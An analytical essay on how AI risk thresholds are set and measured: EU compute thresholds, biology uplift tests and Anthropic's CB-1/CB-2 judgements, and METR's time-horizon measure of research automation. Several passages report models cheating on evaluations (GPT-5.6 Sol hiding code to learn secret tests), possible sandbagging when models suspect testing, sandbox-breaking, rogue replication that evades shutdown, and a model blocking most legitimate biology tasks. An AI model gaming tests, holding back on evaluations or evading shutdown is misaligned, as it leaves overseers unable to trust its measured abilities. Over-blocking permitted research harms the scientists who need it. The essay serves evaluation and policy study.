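Article 51 creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It creates no presumption about models below that threshold, so it gives no basis for treating a training total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP as evidence of safety.

Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are a well-known example. The technical report on its V3 model gives 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which by the second formula comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3 further. R1's results on mathematics and coding tests were close to those of o1, then one of OpenAI's best models. If legislators wanted to catch models that match the most advanced ones, the compute threshold alone would probably have missed R1. The Commission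 could have used its power to designate the model, but only if someone had noticed it first.

### A total that depends on what counts

If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and 5 × 10²⁴ on later training, pretraining alone is well under the EU threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is over it. The EU counts the total because its law covers all activities meant to improve a model before release. California also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted under the 2023 executive order.

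The total also depends on which computation the Commission's guidelines include. If 2 × 10²⁴ of the later computation went on safety tests and on training a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, because the guidelines exclude both. If the developer also used 2 × 10²⁴ to have a model write practice problems, which it kept private, the total returns to 1.1 × 10²⁵. This is true even if the developer used only the best tenth of the problems, because the guidelines count the computation behind the discarded ones too.

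Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations may have used anything from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on the other side of the 10²⁵ threshold.

Who did the later training also matters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a second company had done the later training in the example, it would be far above that limit, since 5 × 10²⁴ is 83% of 6 × 10²⁴. With 1.9 × 10²⁴, it would have been just below.

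### Outside estimates

Lists of models "above the EU threshold" usually come from researchers outside the companies. Pistillo and Villalobos's figure of around 20 models, for example, comes from a public database kept by the research group Epoch AI. These estimates are useful for following trends, but they are not the legal count, because outsiders rarely know how much private synthetic training text a developer generated and discarded, or how close to full capacity its chips ran.

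In one example, the Commission estimates the compute behind an image generator at about 10²³ FLOP, based on 200,000 chip-hours, a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%. At 30% utilisation the estimate would be 6.5 × 10²², and at 70% it would be 1.5 × 10²³. The same relative spread around 10²⁵ would decide whether a model was in the class. The DeepSeek figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is also an outside estimate, and it leaves out the later training that produced R1.

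Regulators may also have trouble checking developers' own numbers. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in October 2025, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex model designs and to verify training runs, including undeclared ones.

### Four ways to gain capability under the line

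Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold.

| Technique | Estimated effect | EU count |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it uses 14.4% of the original compute | Included |
| Reusing an existing model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Leaves out the teacher's own training |
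| Expanding a smaller model | 20% to 76% less training compute | Includes the compute behind the smaller model |
| More computation at run time | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more at run time | Not included |

Fine-tuning is the least worrying of the four because it mostly refines abilities that pretraining produced, and both the EU and California now count fine-tuning compute toward their thresholds.

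Reusing existing models leaves a larger gap between counted compute and capability. In distillation, the best-known form of reuse, a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. If a model would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch, a developer with a suitable teacher might need only 5 × 10²⁴. The EU guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train the teacher, although they count the compute used to generate private training examples. This exclusion is practical because the teacher may belong to another company that keeps its figures secret, but it also lets a developer stay under the threshold by building on a model that exceeds it.

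Expansion means training a small model, enlarging it and continuing to train. A model that would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from scratch would then take between 4.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵, so it may or may not fall below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Counting the smaller model's compute prevents the simplest version of this workaround, in which a developer counts only the compute used after enlarging the model.

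Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. The savings will vary between models, so "10 times" is not a reliable conversion factor for any particular one.

### Computation at run time

A trained model also uses computation each time it answers a question, and the person running it can have it use more by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by producing hundreds of answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at run time usually makes up for about 100 times less in training. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it could sample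 and reason at length.

Unlike the cost of training, the cost of this route recurs with every answer. A company could hardly afford to spend 1,000 times more on each reply in a chatbot with millions of users, but someone with one valuable question, such as how to break into a particular system, might well be able to. The users with the most reason to pay could therefore get abilities from a model beyond what one would expect from its training compute.

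No training threshold can count run-time compute, because it is used after training and often by someone other than the developer. Ansari finds that the EU Act, the revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary code all fail to deal with it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take run-time compute into account, but a model has no single amount of it to add to the total. Testing models with generous amounts of run-time compute is more workable, and OpenAI commits to doing this in its own rulebook.

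Ansari concludes that "training compute determines capability" is now "empirically false at the frontier". That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on run-time compute, but training compute may still correlate strongly with capability across models of very different sizes. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is usually more capable than one trained with 10²². The savings estimates suggest that the problem arises near the threshold, where two models with equal training compute can differ in capability as much as models whose training compute differs ten- or a hundredfold. In the thermometer example's terms, the gap b varies from model to model, and it has probably grown since 2023.

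Another study in the EU's Joint Research Centre collection proposes replacing compute with a combined score on general benchmarks, such as GPQA-diamond (science questions) and HumanEval (coding), and comparing it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. A group of experts would update the method every six months. The combined score would be a much closer measure of capability than compute is. But it would lose the main advantage of compute, since developers can only forecast a benchmark score until they have a model to test, and it would introduce the problems of exam scores.

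### How much a weak proxy matters

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against these thresholds in a 2024 paper. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for improvements made to a model after training. A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just under it without making their models safer, an example of Goodhart's law.

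The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds, but only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would base decisions about safeguards on better evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite them for the view that compute may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Hooker's objections are strongest against treating compute as a measure of risk, which Heim and Koessler do not recommend, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

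Casper and colleagues add that how good a proxy needs to be depends on what the law requires once a model crosses the threshold. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. If crossing a compute threshold only means registering the model with the government, a false alarm creates some paperwork for the company, and the government learns about models it would otherwise have missed. A ban on releasing certain models would need a much better proxy.

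This argument is convincing about false alarms but weaker for models below the threshold, because a registration rule gives regulators no information about them. The EU's duties also go well beyond paperwork, so they need a better proxy than a register would. The right to contest the presumption partly makes up for this.

The strictest proposed use of a compute threshold is a ban on training runs above it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt such runs worldwide. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities as the trigger because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They concede that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold obsolete, and suggest that regulators lower it when broad capability tests show that models need less compute to reach the same performance. For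 example, if models can do with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP what once took 10²⁵, a threshold of 10²⁵ would drop to 2 × 10²⁴.

Belfield describes the opposite adjustment, raising the threshold over time so that it continues to cover only a few models at the frontier. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities also supports raising it, because the definition refers to the most advanced models. Whether to raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold therefore depends on whether it is meant to identify the best models of the day or models that can do certain dangerous things, and more data on compute cannot settle that choice.

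## Biology test scores and thresholds about real-world help

Developers can count training compute precisely, but the total gives little information about what a model would help a person do. The biological and chemical weapons thresholds in their own safety frameworks describe that help, which developers can't safely observe. They instead test their models on related skills and often compare the scores with those of human experts.

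### Whose abilities the thresholds describe

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. According to the *System Card* (2026) published with Claude Opus 5, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. A well-funded team would then no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

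Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the higher threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 still described that threshold in terms of functionally replacing rare expert talent. OpenAI's 2025 rulebook similarly separates helping novices with known threats from helping experts with new ones.

Both of Anthropic's thresholds are about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, but neither gives a number. "Significantly" could mean that a novice's chance of success doubles or that it rises tenfold, so testers have to choose. Such vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining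 how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

The biological thresholds specify who would get the help, but cyber thresholds often don't, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Amazon's framework does refer to a moderately skilled attacker, and one of Microsoft's thresholds to attackers of low to medium skill, but the Anthropic policy they reviewed covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated attacks without specifying the attacker's skill. This omission matters a great deal unless the model would act without any human, as in one part of OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model might help an expert break into a well-defended network but be useless to a novice attempting the same attack, so the same test result could put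 it over or under the threshold depending on which attacker the reader has in mind.

### Tests and human baselines

Developers use several proxies for uplift in biology. The simplest are questions about biological knowledge. Troubleshooting questions come closer to practice, and major developers use the same set of them, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Longer tasks require a model to plan a multi-step process. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good that help is. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't, usually on a written plan and very rarely on laboratory work.

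For each automated test, Anthropic sets a score above which it considers the result notable. The table gives four of these cutoffs and Claude Opus 5's results from July 2026.

| Test | Notable result | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| VCT | At least the experts' average, 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Above |
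| Predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | Above a simple use of an existing protein model | Above |

Two of these cutoffs are human baselines, the scores of a described group of people on the same test. The RNA baseline is the better matched of the two. Its 57 participants came from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology and spent no more than two to three hours on the task. The models had two hours to run programs, and the same rubric applied to both groups. Anthropic also ran a version in which models could study earlier attempts for up to 24 hours, but it doesn't compare those scores with the human ones because the people had no earlier attempts to study.

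The VCT baseline shows how well experts answer these questions, while the CB-1 threshold compares a novice who has the model with a similar novice who doesn't. The experts got about 22% of the questions right, so competent work in virology can't require a high score. Opus 5's score is 2.7 times theirs, but that doesn't make it 2.7 times as good a virologist or 2.7 times as useful to a beginner.

Treating 0.221 as the start of CB-1 would therefore make it a borrowed threshold. Anthropic avoids this by calling such results notable and deciding on the threshold separately. It describes the RNA and gene-therapy tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. It is not confident that score differences on another test, which covers the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, carry over to real attempts.

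### Ruling out and ruling in

To rule a capability out is to show with high confidence that a model lacks it, and to rule it in is to show that the model has it. Suppose a model can't give a novice real help unless it has some skill, such as diagnosing failed experiments, at level s or better:

real help → skill ≥ s

A model whose skill is below s therefore gives no real help. Skill above s doesn't establish whether a model helps, because real help may also depend on other things, such as whether the novice can describe the problem and carry out the advice.

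A score below the cutoff therefore rules out the capability only if the capability requires at least that much skill. The expert average is a doubtful cutoff because a novice can learn a lot from an adviser who is worse than the average expert. The s that matters for novices could be well below 0.221, and a model that scored 0.15 on the VCT might still help them.

The test must also capture the model's full ability. A model that refuses dangerous questions, runs out of time or underperforms on purpose will score too low. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 5, including a "helpful-only" one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Because some high scores are partly luck, this method tends to overstate ability. That bias is sensible when the aim is to rule a capability out, but not when the aim is to rule one in, and a score of 0.802 is close enough to the 0.80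 cutoff for luck to matter.

It is harder to guarantee that newer models are tested at full strength. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its sibling, Fable 5.2, were more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic said it is concerned that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could also hold back on it.

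High scores on biology tests are weak evidence that a model can give real-world help, because the tested skill can differ from the useful one even when they sound alike. In an essay on safety tests, *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) gives the example of a model that finds errors testers have planted in published laboratory protocols. Success at this is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose own experiment has failed. The two abilities may overlap, but showing that they do takes a separate experiment.

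### Why "cannot rule out" leads to safeguards

While models did badly on these tests, developers could cite the low scores to argue that extra protection was unnecessary. They can no longer make that argument once a model outscores the experts, even though nobody has shown that the model gives real help. Anthropic reached this position in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out uplift at the level that called for its "ASL-3" protections, so it released the model with them.

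Acting on such weak evidence is consistent because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a model gives real help towards a weapon, L the expected loss if it does so without safeguards, and C the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × L > C

If L is a thousand times C, that holds for any p above 0.1%. When there is no evidence that the help is absent, a high proxy score can justify a p of that size, but not the p close to 1 needed to state that the model does help people make weapons.

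In its July card, Anthropic called it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and described earlier models as "conservatively treated" as having the capability. In the summary of the September card for Mythos 5.1, it went further and judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities. That judgment needs evidence about what people achieve with the model as well as test scores.

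Biologists bear part of C. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. Anyone can use Fable, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the earlier model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

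Better models will only score higher on the same tests, so any reason to remove the safeguards would have to come from other evidence, such as what people achieve with a model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models helped novices do biology work in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no training in the laboratory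 techniques.

The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapy research. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

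The table gives the main results. The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.759 |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Core tasks, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
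| A typical task of this kind, predicted | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome or in any single task. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the cell-culture difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this analysis leaves out people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons. The last two rows come from a statistical model that the researchers built after seeing how few people had finished. It combines all five tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that AI models help at least somewhat on a typical task.

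The models had a clearer effect on partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given more time, so counting only completed workflows could miss real help.

The main result supports only weak conclusions because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, for example from 6.6% to about 12%. The interval for the main outcome includes both models cutting novices' chances by three quarters and models raising them from 6.6% to about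 17%. The CB-1 threshold doesn't put a number on significant help, so the trial can't show whether even these models crossed it.

### The same models on tests and at the bench

Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on the VCT and on tests of laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. The best models were already outscoring experts on benchmarks of this kind. Anyone predicting the result from these scores would have expected a large effect, and the researchers themselves assumed when planning the study that success would more than double.

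Cloning, the DNA-assembly task, provides the most direct comparison because the models had done well on questions about it. In the laboratory, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. The group with models ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. The final step of cloning was the only step out of 22 where this group was not ahead of the group without models.

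The researchers suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Among participants with access to the models, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

Trials in which participants write a plan instead of carrying it out give much larger effects. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, participants in a virology trial scored 0.27 on average without the model and 0.68 with a version that could act as an agent. That model is much newer than the ones Hong and colleagues used, so the larger effect could come from the better model, the written task, or both.

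For the same reason, the laboratory trial can't show how much help the models of late 2026 would give. Opus 5 scores 0.59 on the VCT, up from 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody knows how much that gain would help at the bench, and the trial suggests that a score above the expert average brought little practical benefit in 2025. Newer models may make fewer errors with sequences, and novices may have become better at using them. The researchers warn against taking their estimate as the worst case. The trial is a much closer proxy for the target property than a quiz, but it left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one process, all of which a real attempt would require.

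### Anthropic's judgements on its latest models

Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the remaining dispute is about CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July it had to decide whether Opus 5 crossed it. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on the VCT (0.59 versus 0.56).

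The company concluded that Opus 5 was weaker, partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run with an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs, and another produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work. The task resembles a specialist's work more than a quiz does, but there were only three runs. A better prompt might also have kept the model from getting stuck, so that failure is a poor basis for ruling out the capability.

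In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5 if the two were so close. Anthropic's answer depends on its judgement that Mythos-class models are more capable in ways the automated tests miss. Anthropic relies on the same judgement when Fable 5.2 passes blocked biology questions to Opus 5, an arrangement that would make little sense if VCT scores were the measure of danger.

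On September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again put the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and had not improved on several of the weaknesses the company considered disqualifying. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the wider biology safeguards it had previously used for Fable.

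In November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 after an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific problems. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. In two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Such statements are weak evidence of uplift, because in the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced.

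Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic never specified what result would have put it above. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement is enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz doubts this method will catch a decisive change in advance. The low feasibility scores are good evidence for the current verdict, since a team using a model that could replace a leading specialist would presumably produce feasible plans. But without a cutoff set beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether a score of 5 next year would change the verdict. If Anthropic set a cutoff of, say, 6 out of 10, it would still need evidence linking that score to real-world help, but readers could at least check whether a model had reached it.

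## Task length and thresholds about automated AI research

Safety frameworks also set thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research itself. If a company's models did most of the work of building their successors, the models' abilities could grow faster than the company could test them or protect them from theft. Measuring the speedup is safer than having a novice try to make a weapon, but it requires estimating how fast the same research would have gone without AI. For much of 2025 and 2026, evaluators relied on a substitute called the time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, devised it.

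### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure for measuring it.

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
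2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
3. It runs each agent six times on every task.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer, to the agent's success rates.

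The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as t increases.

In November 2025 METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These imply a β of roughly 0.82. On the same curve, the model would have a 29% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour one.

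The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares its task lengths with the work of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code base might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

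### From 2 hours 42 minutes to "low risk"

METR used the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result to judge two properties other than task length. The first is AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with researchers who have no AI help, or otherwise setting off a rapid intelligence explosion. The second is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run and evade attempts to shut them down. METR concluded that, if past trends held, further development at OpenAI over the next six months was unlikely to lead to either. This argument depends on four premises.

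1. The measured horizon is not far below what the model can do.
2. Horizons will keep growing at something like their past rate.
3. Agents do no better in real settings than on benchmarks.
4. Both dangers require more ability than a 20-hour horizon represents.

METR focused most of its testing on the first premise. The 95% interval for the horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting as successes the runs in which the model cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing both gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR also looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found none. Part of the support came from OpenAI's own statements, such as that it had not suppressed any relevant capability. METR did not verify them.

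For the second premise, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It assumed OpenAI might have had a similar model in internal use 60 days before release. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections, which METR treated as the worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most ways of doing the projection would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

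The third premise determines whether the proxy is too high or too low. METR had seen agents solve hour-long coding problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. If benchmarks overstate practical ability, so does the time horizon, and a low time horizon is good evidence that practical ability is low too.

The fourth premise connects task length to research speed, and METR supported it with an estimate of how long people take to check an agent's work. If an agent writes code instantly, but reviewing and correcting it takes a person a fraction r of the time they would have needed to write it, the speed-up can't exceed 1/r. METR expected r to be above 10% in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require almost fully automated engineering with little oversight. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half of 20-hour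 tasks and more than a fifth of day-long ones, so people could not safely stop checking its work. For rogue replication, METR argued that an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would need to be much more reliable on much more complicated operations.

This reasoning explains why the proxy bears on the target property, which a borrowed threshold does not. But METR did not name a horizon at which it would have reached the opposite conclusion about the two dangers. The 20 hours are only the top of a forecast that METR judged too low for danger.

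### Do benchmark results carry over to real work?

METR's best evidence for the third premise was its own randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Agents at the time had 50% horizons of about an hour, which would have led many people to expect AI to clearly help on short tasks.

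The trial supports the claim that useful help lags behind benchmark scores, but it did not test AI research, and its participants were unusually hard to help. They already had the background knowledge that METR's paid professionals lacked, so an agent that could match a new hire would have been less useful to them. The trial also tested tools from early 2025, and a year later the gap might be smaller, or absent for some kinds of work.

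Manual review of agents' code provides a second kind of evidence. METR's benchmark uses automated tests, which check whether a program does what the task specified. A maintainer deciding whether to accept the code also cares whether other people can understand it and whether it fits the rest of the project. METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole, and code that had passed the tests rarely passed manual review. Each rejected piece of code adds to r in the calculation above, because someone has to find and fix the fault. The original time-horizon study had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

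Later work has made the size of the gap harder to establish. In July 2026 METR (2026) called it very difficult to run an experiment that accurately estimates how much AI helps researchers. Developers who depend on AI may be unwilling to take on tasks they might have to complete without it, and those could be the tasks where it helps most. METR has therefore turned partly to surveys. In its spring 2026 questionnaire, it asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of what people produced, since a developer who writes twice as many programs may not have produced twice the value. METR (2026) described surveys as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. The main flaw is that people answer complicated numerical questions inaccurately.

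### When the tasks ran out

A set of tasks can measure a long horizon only if it includes long tasks that agents still fail. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR estimated the longest horizon its tasks could measure by considering a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent's result on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes when faulty tasks were excluded. METR had therefore not shown that its tasks could measure a horizon of 20 hours, the upper bound in its safety argument.

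In early 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. The latest models already succeeded at most of the tasks. The change also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. METR had worked out its 20-hour bound with the old tasks, so comparing it with a horizon from the new ones would need a conversion. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

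METR's measurement of another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was even less certain because the model cheated. METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another task, it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

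| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Nobody knows which is true of a given run. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. This choice mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR found only 14 cheating runs among 385. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

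METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 rulebook defines this as fully automated AI research, which could mean a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both suggested that it was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks.

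The verdict is plausible because full automation is a very demanding standard, but the evidence for it is weaker than the argument of November 2025. An evaluator who relies on a long-term trend has little warning of a model that departs from it, which is the case they most need to catch, and the other scores came from the developer. Finding that a model is no better than its rivals also shows that it falls short of the threshold only if the rivals do, so the conclusion needs separate evidence about what the best models contribute to research.

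### Measuring the speed of research

Such evidence has to come from inside the companies. The three organisations' thresholds also refer to different speeds, so a single estimate can't be compared with all of them.

| Threshold | Quantity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| METR's research automation threat | Researchers' speed with AI compared with their speed without it | More than 10 times |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Time taken to produce a new generation of models | A fifth of the 2024 time, or a superhuman research agent |
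| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | Overall progress in capabilities | Twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches its own threshold. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI building better AI.

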